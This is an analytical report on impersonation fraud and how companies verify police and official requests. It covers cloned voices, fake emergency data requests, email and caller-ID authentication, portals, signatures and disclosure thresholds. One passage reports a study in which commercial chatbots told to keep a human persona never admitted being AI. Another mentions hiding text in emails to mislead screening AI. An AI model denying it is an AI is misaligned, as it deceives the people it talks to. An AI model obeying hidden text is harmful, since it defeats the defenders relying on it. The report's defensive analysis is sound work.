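AI supplied the voices and images in this account, but the rest of the scheme used methods familiar to earlier fraudsters. The agreement kept the employee from asking colleagues, and the lawyer's second opinion came from the same fraudsters. Prosecutors say one defendant read the lawyer's part from a handwritten script. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that scammers also impersonated a chief executive and a lawyer to defraud Fideuram, which sent $108 million and had yet to recover about €36 million.

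### Fake senior officials and long conversations

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using texts and AI-generated voice messages. By December it had traced the activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials among those impersonated. The targets included the officials' relatives and acquaintances.

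The impostor starts with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. There the impostor may discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a seat on a company's board. The requests come later and have included money, a copy of the target's passport, an introduction to someone the target knows, and an authentication code that would give the impostor the target's contact list. Introductions and contact lists are useful because the next target then hears from, or through, someone they already trust.

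A voice message suits this purpose because, as with the Arup recordings, the impersonator doesn't have to answer questions. The FBI has not published the number of victims, and Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported getting no immediate answer about how many people had received the messages. Others have copied the method or arrived at it independently. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) described a similar campaign, and Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reported an FBI warning about cloned candidates' voices before the midterm elections.

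AI chatbots can now write much of an impersonator's side of conversations like these, which used to require a person, and asking whether they are AI may not expose them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three commercial models instructed to keep up a human persona. Researchers asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times per question, and none of the answers disclosed that it was. The hackers who say they wrote to Revolut for months needed someone to attend to that one bank throughout. With a chatbot, a fraudster could presumably write to hundreds of institutions at once, although nobody has published a measurement of how often such conversations succeed against an institution.

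### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints in its annual report for the first time in 2025.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
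| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

These figures, which make AI look like a minor factor in the frauds that matter most here, are almost certainly too low. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it mentions AI, and a victim can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a fluent email. Voice clones are similarly hard to count, because the people best placed to report one are those it failed to convince. The FBI itself says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

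If the $129 million alleged in the indictment was taken evenly over the scheme's 20 months, about $77 million was taken in 2025, more than twice the FBI's figure for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States and others may never have filed a complaint, but the gap is hard to explain if the FBI's figure included most cases.

Listeners in the Barrington study also mistook a third of real voices for AI, so some victims who report a clone probably spoke to a person. Overall, though, undercounting seems a much larger problem than overcounting. But even if the FBI had recorded only a tenth of the AI-related losses from business email compromise, AI would still have played a part in only about 10 per cent of the total.

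That is plausible because impersonation worked well before these tools existed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a study of nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body. Appeals to authority and urgency influenced people to click, but employees in focus groups said they relied on other things, such as whether the sender seemed authentic. A person can write "the director needs this by noon" without AI. Where a fraudster has broken into a real email thread, as in Portland, the stolen correspondence provides the names, the tone and the amount due.

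### What AI does not supply

AI has sharply cut what a mimic pays to show certain signs, above all a familiar voice. But a realistic imitation of a finance director does not give the impostor control of the director's email account, the phone that the bank has registered for approving payments, or the secret key that signs the company's documents. None of these depends on how convincing the sender sounds. (An AI system that is good at hacking might steal the key, but that is a separate ability from imitation.)

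The behaviour of well-equipped impostors supports this. The people posing as cabinet members could clone a voice but still had to ask their targets for authentication codes. Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, reports that Russian intelligence officers have been trying to trick high-risk users into giving up the backup recovery keys to their Signal accounts. AI helps indirectly, because a persuasive message can get a key from its owner, but the impostor has to obtain each key separately.

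An impostor may never need a key or registered device. Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The employee could already access the accounts and make payments, so the fraudsters only had to persuade him to do so. Keys and registered devices protect an institution only when it requires them before acting.

### Using AI to detect impostors

Recipients can use the same models to screen their mail. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. It caught 97 per cent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the genuine ones. The models they tested did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was.

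Eighteen genuine emails are far too few to establish a false alarm rate, however. A model that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of genuine mail would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of these 18. The false alarm rate matters because nearly all of an office's mail is genuine. If one email in 1,000 is phishing and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 11 emails in every 1,000, and ten of them would be genuine.

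Ordinary filters did much worse against personalised emails. The university's commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. They point out that a filter could have blocked the emails once it had the reused sender names, which would help later recipients more than the first.

Some companies use AI to help analysts examine emails that staff have reported. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which used emails reported by Microsoft employees, discusses letting analysts skip every email the AI has judged harmless. This saves the most time when few reported emails are malicious. The risk is that no analyst will see the phishing emails that the AI wrongly judges harmless.

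Voices are harder to screen. Barrington and colleagues note that most tools for detecting fake media work on recordings and cannot check a live call. An employee may therefore have sent the money before anyone tests the recording.

Heiding and Lermen doubt that any content-based detector can be reliable, because a fraudulent message and a legitimate one can be word for word the same. A real supplier that changes banks sends much the same email as an impostor. Criminals can also test their messages against the models that defenders use and rewrite them until they pass, or hide text in an email to mislead the AI that reads it. Heiding and Lermen think that having recipients cryptographically verify who sent a message is more robust.

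## How requests are verified and how each check fails

Most email and many phone calls carry some cryptographic evidence of their origin. This evidence identifies a domain or a phone number, but the recipient needs to know who is making the request. Institutions therefore add other checks, such as calling the requester back, reading the paperwork or requiring police to register in advance. Impostors have got past most of these checks at least once, often by using a stolen account that meets the requirements.

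### Email-domain authentication

The original rules for email let any computer put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards restrict this, and the receiving mail server applies them automatically:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. SPF looks at a return address that readers normally don't see, so a message can pass while showing somebody else's address in the From line.
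- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a digital signature. A valid one shows that the message went through a server holding the domain's key and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties the other two to what the reader sees. A message passes only if the domain in the From line matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. The owner also publishes a policy on failures, which can be to deliver them anyway, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

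A pass shows that the message came through the domain's own systems, but not who wrote it or whether the domain belongs to a police force. Someone who registers a look-alike domain, as Charter's impostor did, can set up all three standards on it and pass every time. Staff can't rule out an odd address by its ending either, because American police agencies use .gov, .us, .org and .com, as TechSpot notes. Email from a compromised account also passes, which is how Discord came to trust such an account. The requests to Revolut passed too, and staff fulfilled them as routine legal compliance, according to *Revolut Confirms Data Breach Through Fake Government Requests* (Poireault, 2026).

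In November 2021, an outside hacker sent email from a real fbi.gov address without taking over anyone's mailbox. Most of the messages were false warnings about cyberattacks. The hacker also wrote to KrebsOnSecurity (2021) from the same address, and that email's headers showed that it came from the FBI's own internet address. The hacker had used the Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal, a website the FBI uses to share information with other police forces. Anyone could apply for an account, and the portal emailed each applicant a passcode. Because of a coding error, the applicant's browser supplied the subject and text of that email, so an applicant could change both and make the FBI's server send the email to other people.

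About 100,000 people received the false warnings, according to NBC News figures in NPR's *Hackers sent spam emails from FBI accounts, agency confirms* (2021). The FBI blamed a software misconfiguration. It said the server only sent notifications for the portal and was not part of the bureau's corporate email, and that nobody had accessed data on its network. It fixed the flaw and told its partners to ignore the messages.

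The difference between the two mail systems matters to the FBI's own security, but a company receiving a message from fbi.gov would not have known about it. The hacker told KrebsOnSecurity that they could have sent more convincing emails to trick companies into handing over data. They sent an obvious hoax instead, which is probably one reason the flaw was discovered so quickly.

### Caller-ID authentication

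The telephone equivalent is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which the United States required large phone companies to adopt by mid-2021. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call, giving the number and one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and knows the customer is allowed to use that number. A B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can label or block the call.

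Even an A rating does not identify the person speaking. The signed statement also gets lost when a call crosses older equipment, and a call from abroad often arrives with a C or no rating, so the rating does little to distinguish a foreign detective from a foreign fraudster.

The ratings are only as reliable as the company that gives them. In January 2024, calls using a clone of President Biden's voice displayed a number belonging to a former chair of New Hampshire's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had given them an A. It later agreed to pay $1 million to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator.

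### Callbacks

A callback protects against spoofed numbers because a call to a department's real number reaches the department, whatever number the impostor displayed. TechSpot reports that the group that deceived Charter spoofed the sheriff's office's phone number. This would not have helped them if Charter had looked up the number and dialled it.

A recording that the same group shared with WIRED captures a member of Amazon's law enforcement response team calling to confirm an emailed request. The hackers were on the other end, so the employee had evidently called a number that they supplied. A call like this confirms only that the requester can be reached at that number.

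Amazon's spokesperson said the company had blocked the impostor after noticing irregularities and had since added safeguards, which he would not describe. The company said fewer than ten customers were affected, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Hackers found a way to get Apple, Amazon, and other tech giants*. Presumably it noticed the irregularities only after releasing some data.

The FBI's 2024 notice advises companies with doubts to contact "the sender and originating authority". If someone has stolen the sender's account, only contacting the originating authority helps. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, also recommended confirmation callbacks after the 2022 revelations, according to Android Authority.

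An agency's website may not provide an independent phone number for checking a request. One of KrebsOnSecurity's sources said that some impostors get into police email by first breaking into the agency's website and then creating new mailboxes for themselves. Someone with that much control could presumably also change the phone number on the contact page, though no published case describes this. A number that the company recorded before the request arrived is safer. Even with the right number, a company that calls a small department at night may find nobody on duty who knows about the case.

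The check also depends on whom the company asks for. If a switchboard confirms that Detective Jones works there, the request could still come from an impostor who knew that and used Jones's name. The company needs to find out whether the department sent the request, and a supervisor is a better person to ask than Jones, who might be misusing real authority.

### Document review

Reviewers also check the request for mistakes the FBI warns about, such as pasted signatures and references to the wrong country's laws. This can reveal a faulty document, but the absence of errors is only weak evidence that a request is genuine, because laws, seals and officers' names are public.

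TechSpot reports that the group behind the Charter request used real officers' names and accurate badge numbers, copied genuine legal citations and checked judges' schedules. Many companies publish guidelines for police on how to submit a request, and impostors can use them to learn what reviewers expect. Review can work, as when PayPal refused a forged treaty request, but impostors who can buy stolen subpoenas have real documents to copy.

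A reviewer can verify court papers by asking the court. Relying on the sender's domain is therefore less dangerous for a subpoena or warrant than for an emergency data request, where there is no court to ask (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). A reviewer could still look for independent evidence of the emergency, such as a missing-person notice, but many real emergencies leave no public trace in their first hours.

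### Registered portals

With a law-enforcement portal, a company does most of its checking before the first request. An officer applies for an account and, once the company approves it, sends requests through it. The company can require a second login factor, record which devices the officer uses and close the account if something looks wrong, none of which it can do with a police force's email.

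In early 2022, Facebook, Google and Microsoft took requests through portals with registered accounts, while Snapchat and Twitter used forms on their websites. Apple and Discord took emergency requests by email, and AT&T and T-Mobile required a fax. Microsoft's portal did not cover its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave data to impostors in 2021, but it is not clear whether their request came through its portal.

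A portal is only as reliable as its registration process. Amazon's portal asks applicants for details to authenticate their professional credentials and sends a verification code to their phone. The code shows only that the applicant has the phone, so catching someone who is posing as a police officer depends on how carefully the other details are checked.

Google's law enforcement portal accepts only applicants whom Google has put on an approved list, so a police email address alone is not enough. In September 2025, however, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted a screenshot of what appeared to be Google's confirmation of a new account. Google told reporters that someone had created a fraudulent account, but that it had disabled the account and nobody had used it to make requests or obtain data (TechRadar, *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive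 law enforcement portal*). Paganini (2025) reported in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* that the group also claimed access to an FBI background-check system. The FBI declined to comment.

Google has not explained how the account passed registration. The impostor might have deceived a reviewer or used a real officer's details. If Google's statement is complete, the registration check failed, but the portal did not release any data. The group may have been more interested in showing off the account than in using it, since announcing it on Telegram was likely to get it shut down.

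### Kodex

Kodex runs portals for other companies. Matt Donahue and a co-founder started it in 2021, after Donahue left the FBI, because he thought too many companies were checking the same officers separately without sharing what they found.

A police officer who wants records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, first registers with Kodex. Kodex rates each officer or agency, somewhat like a credit score, and the rating improves with a history of valid requests. If an officer with little history sends an emergency request, the company sees a warning that Kodex has verified the email domain but is still trying to confirm the emergency. Kodex also limits which devices can sign in to an account and monitors accounts for unusual behaviour.

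The ratings draw on requests to all of Kodex's clients. One client can't read a request sent to another, but it can see that the same officer has made requests elsewhere, which internet addresses the officer used, and how old the officer's email address is. If one company identifies a fake request, Kodex can warn the rest, which matters because impostors often send requests to several companies from one stolen mailbox.

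By November 2024, 60 companies were sending all their police requests through Kodex. Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in the previous twelve months, and that 485 of them (30 per cent) had failed a second-level verification. In the same period it suspended nearly 4,000 police users, including 460 in the United States and 1,521 in the Asia-Pacific region.

The 30 per cent of emergency requests that Kodex reported as failing verification were not necessarily fake. A real request might fail because nobody at the station answered, or because the danger was less serious or less immediate than the officer said. The officer in the Verizon case was real, but a judge later found that there had been no emergency.

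The published total does not show how many of the 485 requests that failed the check were fake. If only 2 per cent of the 1,597 requests were fake, or about 32, and the check caught all of them, the other 453 failures would have come from real officers, and the check would have turned down 29 per cent of genuine requests. But all 485 could also have been fake, along with some of the 1,112 that passed. The suspensions are just as hard to interpret. They outnumber all the emergency requests, so many of them must have had other causes.

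Donahue said in 2022 that emergency requests made up less than 3 per cent of requests through Kodex, compared with 5 to 30 per cent elsewhere. Perhaps registration discourages officers from calling something an emergency when it isn't. But cryptocurrency exchanges probably get fewer requests about missing children than phone companies do, so the difference may be due more to Kodex's clients than to registration.

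All these numbers come from Kodex, which sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Its customers presumably want fakes caught and genuine requests answered, but nobody outside the company has published a test of how often either happens.

A member of the group behind the Charter request said the group had also sent requests through Kodex itself, using compromised police accounts, before Kodex locked it out. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots from inside one such account, which apparently belonged to a national police force. From one page, the user could address a request to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Coinbase, Fidelity, Roblox and others. A shared portal makes a stolen account easier to notice, but it may also make the account more useful to the thief until someone notices.

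The Charter group also claimed to be negotiating with an American deputy whose personal details were online, offering to take them down if he rented out his access. If he agreed, the requests could come from his own account and even his usual device, and Kodex would have to notice that his behaviour had changed.

### How a digital signature works

Passwords and police email addresses are easy to steal partly because people type them into things. A digital signature depends on a secret that its holder never has to send to anyone:

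1. The signer's device generates two linked numbers. The private key stays on the device, and anyone may have the public key.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, checks who the signer is. It then issues a certificate that links the signer's name or office to the public key.
3. To sign a document, the device first calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. Changing a single letter changes the hash. The device combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
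4. The recipient's software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
5. The software also checks that a certificate authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that nobody has revoked it.

RSA is one of the oldest signature methods still in wide use. In a toy version, the public numbers are n = 33 and e = 3, the private number is d = 7, and the document's hash is 4. The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides that by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If someone had altered the document so that its hash became 5, the check would fail.

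Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private number. Real systems commonly use values of n with more than 600 digits, which are far harder to split.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key approved exactly this document. It doesn't prove that the person was the key's rightful holder or that the contents are true, since an officer can sign a false account of a kidnapping.

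A signature check fails when an attacker steals the signing key, because the forged signatures are then mathematically valid. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the electronic passes that let people into their email. They read mail at 22 organisations, including the State Department, whose staff noticed the intrusion about a month after it began. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

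Storing a signing key on a smart card or similar hardware makes the key much harder to steal, because the card signs without revealing it. A thief must then take the card and learn its PIN, or control the officer's computer while the card is in it.

The certificate authority can fail too. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one for Google's domain to spy on Gmail users in Iran, although no Google key had leaked. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely, and the Dutch government had to replace certificates on its websites.

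### Revocation

When the holder reports a stolen key, the certificate authority adds the certificate to a public list of revoked ones, or marks it as revoked in a service that recipients can query. From then on, a recipient who checks will reject new signatures made with that key.

A thief can use a copied key until the officer notices and recipients download the updated list. If the thief copies the key on Monday, the officer notices on Friday and recipients download the list once a day, the thief has up to five days. The hackers who deceived Revolut say they used their stolen mailbox for months. A copied key might go unnoticed for just as long, because the original still works. An officer would probably notice a stolen smart card sooner, because the card itself would be gone.

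Recipients also have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Some software accepts a certificate if the revocation service does not answer, because otherwise a broken server could block all genuine requests. Revocation does not recover data that a company has already sent. To decide which past requests were genuine, the company needs a trustworthy record of when each signature was made and must know roughly when the signing key was stolen.

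### The US bill and the EU regulation

In July 2021, a bipartisan group of US senators, including Ron Wyden, introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. They were responding to forgers who had pasted judges' signatures onto false orders, partly to get unfavourable reviews taken down (KrebsOnSecurity, 2022). The bill would have required federal, state and tribal courts to digitally sign orders for surveillance, web domain seizures and the removal of online content, using technology that met National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards. It would also have paid for state and tribal courts to adopt the technology.

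The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Even if it had passed, it would not have stopped fake emergency data requests, because judges don't sign genuine ones. It might have pushed impostors towards these requests by making court orders harder to forge.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state order a communications or online service provider in another to produce data without first going through the second country's courts. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to someone's life.

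Judges and prosecutors issue or approve these orders, and only a judge or court can approve one for the contents of messages. In an emergency, police may order basic subscriber data first if there is no time to get approval and national law would allow this in a similar domestic case. They must then seek approval within 48 hours, and if it is refused, they must withdraw the order and delete the data. This rule corrects hasty orders by honest officers but wouldn't stop an impostor from keeping the data. The missing approval would at least give someone a reason to look into the request.

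The regulation also creates a secure system in which authorities and providers exchange orders through authorised access points. An order that arrives from an ordinary mailbox should therefore look suspicious, even if the mailbox really belongs to the police. This is a major improvement on requiring a company to decide whether an unfamiliar email address in another country is real.

However, the regulation allows other secure channels when the system is down or unsuitable, which gives an impostor an excuse for writing by email. An outsider who takes over an authorised user's account might also send orders through the system itself. A European reviewer has more reason to suppress doubts than a US one, because providers can face fines of up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to comply, whereas the US emergency clauses only permit disclosure.

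The regulation doesn't cover financial services, so it probably wouldn't have governed the requests to Revolut even if the fraudsters had sent them after August. It also doesn't cover requests from police outside the EU. It is too early to say how well the exchange system keeps impostors out.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Signatures also depend on the underlying mathematical problems being as hard to solve as people think. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the methods used to secure the internet while testing its unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they have been there all along. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, but they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

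The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) stresses agility, the ability to replace an algorithm when it fails.

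The public can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures or only other uses of cryptography, such as keeping messages secret. If they did affect a signature method, an impostor could forge an officer's signature without ever having the officer's card. Unlike with a stolen key, revoking and replacing the officer's certificate would not help if the new one used the same mathematics, so everyone using that method would have to switch to another.

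Estonia has had to make a change of this kind to its identity cards, which most residents have and can use to sign documents. In 2017, researchers found a flaw in how the chips in about 750,000 of the cards generated their keys. In principle, it allowed someone to calculate a private key from the public one. The government suspended the affected certificates that November and let people update their cards online. It did this within months because it ran one system and knew who held each card. Replacing the signing equipment of 18,000 American police agencies would probably take far longer.

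### Whether the problem is unfixable

In 2022, Nicholas Weaver argued that the internet has no general way to establish who anyone is. He called the problem of fake emergency requests "fundamentally unfixable" unless online identity was rethought on a national scale. He suggested that the FBI vouch for every police force, which would make the FBI a central identity provider, the one body that companies rely on to confirm who is a police officer.

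Such a body would let a company recognise a small department in another state. The company would need to trust only one issuer, and a forged letterhead or look-alike domain would be useless. The provider would still have to work out whether a particular officer had made a particular request, which was Weaver's own doubt. An error by the issuer would also affect everyone who relied on it. The FBI's portal incident was a small example. When KrebsOnSecurity asked the FBI in 2022 whether anyone had used its systems to send fake emergency requests, the FBI declined to answer.

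The checks differ in which kind of impostor they can stop:

| Check | Forged evidence | Stolen account or key | Real official exceeding their powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email-domain authentication | Stops spoofing, but not look-alikes | No | No |
| Caller-ID authentication | Stops some spoofing | No | No |
| Document review | Catches careless forgeries | If the paperwork is wrong | Sometimes |
| Callback to an independent number | Usually | Usually | If a supervisor answers |
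| Registered portal | If registration is careful | If the behaviour looks unusual | Rarely |
| Digital signature | Yes, while the mathematics holds | Only after revocation | No |
| Central identity provider | If enrolment is careful | Only after revocation | No |

Weaver's proposal to rebuild online identity would mostly strengthen the first column. He was too optimistic about it, because the most troublesome impostors already have real accounts, and a national identity system would not prevent an officer from losing control of an account.

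He was probably too pessimistic about smaller ones. A company only needs to recognise a few tens of thousands of agencies, not everyone on the internet, and each agency can keep its own list of officers. Mark Rasch's objection that a master list would change all the time is weaker if nobody has to maintain the whole list. The EU's exchange system and Kodex both work with a limited group of registered users, and neither needed a new kind of internet.

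Rasch's other objection, that one insecure account is enough, still applies. Suppose again that each of 18,000 agencies independently has a chance p of having a compromised account at a given moment. To keep the chance that at least one agency has a compromised account below 5 per cent, p would have to be under about three in a million, which no plausible improvement in police passwords will achieve.

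An independent second check changes the result. Let r be the chance that an impostor who controls an agency's account can also defeat a callback to that agency. The chance that at least one agency is usable is then

1 − (1 − pr)^18,000.

If p is one in a thousand and r is one in a hundred, this is about 16 per cent, whereas without the callback it is nearly 100 per cent. These values are illustrative, and r would be much higher for an agency whose website the impostor also controls. However, the calculation shows why adding a second, separate check can help more than greatly improving the first.

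Weaver is right that some impostors will always get through, but companies can make impersonation much harder without waiting for a redesign of online identity, and many have not done so. SEARCH, a nonprofit, lists contact details for the legal-response teams of more than 700 companies, and Kodex found that over 80 per cent of those companies still accepted data requests by email.

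## How strict an emergency check should be

Calling a police department back takes time, and in a real emergency someone may be in danger while a reviewer waits for an answer. How strict a check should be depends on how likely a request is to be fake, how much harm a delay does and how much harm an impostor could do with the data.

### How many requests companies receive

Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026) lists 36,695 emergency requests from US police in the second half of 2025, out of 156,368 demands for customer data (23 per cent). In the first half of 2026 there were 35,001 out of 173,827 (20 per cent). The share fell partly because Verizon had begun counting renewals of wiretap and similar orders, which raised the total. Verizon has received roughly 180 to 200 emergency requests a day since 2021. Officers must certify in writing that someone is in danger, but an impostor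 can sign the same form.

AT&T's *Transparency Report* records 16,176 such requests for the second half of 2025. Neither company publishes the share of emergency requests it refuses, but Apple does. In the same six months, Apple received 3,343 emergency requests worldwide and provided data in 79 per cent of cases. It rejected or challenged 258 (8 per cent) and gave no data in the other 433, for example because it had none. For US requests, it provided data in 75 per cent of cases and rejected or challenged 10 per cent. The rejections don't show how many requests were fake, because Apple also turns down requests that are unclear or don't describe an emergency.

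Emergency requests from EU authorities to eight large online companies rose from 2,657 in 2018 to 28,608 in 2024, according to Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence*. They rose by 32 per cent in 2024 alone, and Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) warns that the increase is straining the companies' response teams.

### What delay has cost

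The best-known case of delay began in June 2007, when a man kidnapped 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop's car park in Overland Park, Kansas. Her family and the police repeatedly asked Verizon for her phone's location. Her mother told Congress that the company released it on the third day, after an FBI agent reached the right people (Smith, 2016, *Prepared Testimony of Melissa Smith*). The next morning, searchers working with an engineer found her body in about 45 minutes.

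Accounts of the delay differ. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Kelsey Smith Act* (2016), a report on the bill named after her, attributes it to a lack of clear legal guidance and says Verizon eventually required a subpoena. Smith says Verizon told her that customer service staff had kept handling the case instead of escalating it. A Verizon lawyer told the family that they had used the wrong word by asking for a "ping".

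Kelsey Smith's abductor murdered her the same day, according to *The Kelsey Smith Act Would Force Cell Providers to Turn Private User Data Over*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Faster disclosure by Verizon might therefore not have saved her, and her mother does not hold the company responsible for her death. But faster disclosure would have spared the family days of not knowing what had happened to her.

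Two other cases ended better. In December 2005, a thief in Riverside County, California, drove off in a car with a ten-month-old baby inside. Government Technology's *Communication Breakdown* reports that after well over an hour, the carrier Sprint Nextel still had not released the location of a phone in the car. The thief abandoned the car and the baby was unharmed. In February 2023, police in Illinois asked Volkswagen's tracking service to find a stolen car with a two-year-old inside. Taylor (2023) reports that the service's representative wanted $150 first because the subscription had expired. The delay lasted about 30 minutes, according to IT World Canada, and by then police had found the car by other means.

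None of these delays demonstrably caused a death or injury, though the two children were lucky. Quick disclosure can clearly help. Smith describes how police recovered a baby in another stolen car in Kansas in less than forty minutes, under a state law she had campaigned for.

Only Sprint's delay had much to do with verifying who was asking. The company wanted a fax on police letterhead, and the county's undersheriff guessed that an inexperienced operator had treated the call as routine. The other delays came from confusion and a billing rule. The cases are good evidence that companies need staff who recognise an emergency, but they are weak evidence against a quick identity check.

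### The decision when there is no time to check

Suppose a reviewer must answer at once. Let p be the chance that the request is fake, R the harm of refusing a genuine request and D the harm of disclosing to an impostor. Disclosing causes an expected harm of pD, and refusing causes (1 − p)R. Disclosing is better when

pD < (1 − p)R, which simplifies to p < R/(R + D).

The values here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If refusing a real request does 100 units of harm (R) and disclosing to an impostor does 25 (D), a reviewer should refuse only when the request is more than 80 per cent likely to be fake. That threshold is R/(R + D), or 100/125. A reviewer who thinks a request is 60 per cent likely to be fake should still comply, because the expected harm is 15 from disclosing and 40 from refusing, which explains why sensible reviewers comply despite serious doubts.

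The result depends heavily on R, which is an average over all genuine requests, including those where the police would find the person anyway. If refusing a genuine request does the full harm in only one case in ten, R is 10 and the threshold falls to 29 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent of emergency requests that failed Kodex's second check, though many of those may have been genuine.

A company may set its threshold higher than the rule's because it would get much of the blame if a child died after it refused to help. The customer, by contrast, bears most of D and may never learn where the impostor got the address. The rule also treats p as fixed, although lax checking attracts impostors.

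### What a quick check is worth

Most reviewers have at least a few minutes. Suppose a quick check passes every genuine request and catches a share c of fakes, while the delay costs each genuine requester T. Without the check, the expected harm of disclosing is pD. With it, the expected harm is p(1 − c)D from the fakes that get through, plus (1 − p)T from the delay. The check is worth making when

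pcD > (1 − p)T.

If D stays at 25, 5 per cent of requests are fake (p), and the check catches 70 per cent of the fakes (c), the left side is 0.875. The check is then worthwhile if T is below 0.875/0.95, or about 0.92. It reduces the share of fakes from 5 per cent of all requests to 0.015/0.965, or about 1.6 per cent, of those that pass.

A T of 0.92 is less than 1 per cent of the harm of an outright refusal. If that harm built up evenly over 24 hours, the check could take about 13 minutes, which is enough for a phone call. If it built up over two hours, the check could take only about one minute. A single rule for all emergencies would therefore be too slow for some and too lax for others.

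Companies can reduce T without weakening the check. One employee can call the department while another looks up the data. A bill introduced in California after the Riverside case would have had carriers call officers back with the location instead of waiting for a fax. If the carrier dials a number it already has for the agency, the call that delivers the data also serves as a callback and adds almost no delay.

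Some checks take only seconds. EFF describes a stalker who got a person's address and phone logs from Verizon with a fake warrant. He wrote from a free email account, used the name of an officer who did not exist in the department and left out a form his state requires. The email address alone was good reason for a reviewer to stop, and the same check would work for emergency requests.

The assumption that every genuine request passes matters more than it looks. Suppose the check wrongly fails a share f of genuine requests, and the company refuses everything that fails. The condition becomes

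pcD > (1 − p)(T + fR).

Even if the check takes no time, f now has to be below about 0.92 per cent. If the check fails one genuine request in 100, a request that fails it is 79 per cent likely to be fake, just under the 80 per cent at which refusal becomes the better choice. So a failed check should usually lead to another check, such as a call to a supervisor. Refusing immediately makes sense only if the evidence of fraud is very strong or the emergency can wait.

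Staff time is a smaller obstacle. Ten minutes on each of Verizon's 200 daily requests would add up to about 33 hours of work a day, which a company of that size can staff. A small company with one person on call at night would find it harder.

### Harm that can be undone

A bank can sometimes freeze a fraudulent transfer before the money is lost, which lowers the average D. Nobody can take back a customer's home address once an impostor has it. The customer can move, but moving is expensive and the impostor may find the new address too.

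A short wait is easier to reverse than a disclosure, since a reviewer who says "not yet" can still disclose ten minutes later. The only drawback is that the person in danger could be harmed during the wait. Reviewers therefore have a reason to hold a doubtful request briefly when the described emergency allows it.

Different requests therefore call for different thresholds, as these invented values show:

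| Request | R | D | Comply if the chance of a fake is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data, as in the first example | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Data about someone hiding from a stalker | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Data police could probably do without | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| Transfer of money the company has already frozen | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The last row applies to Donahue's example of an impostor who first asks for a freeze and later for a transfer. Freezing an account for a day on thin evidence is often reasonable. Once the money is frozen, a genuine investigation loses little if the company takes a week to confirm the transfer order. The company should check that order as thoroughly as if it had never heard from the sender.

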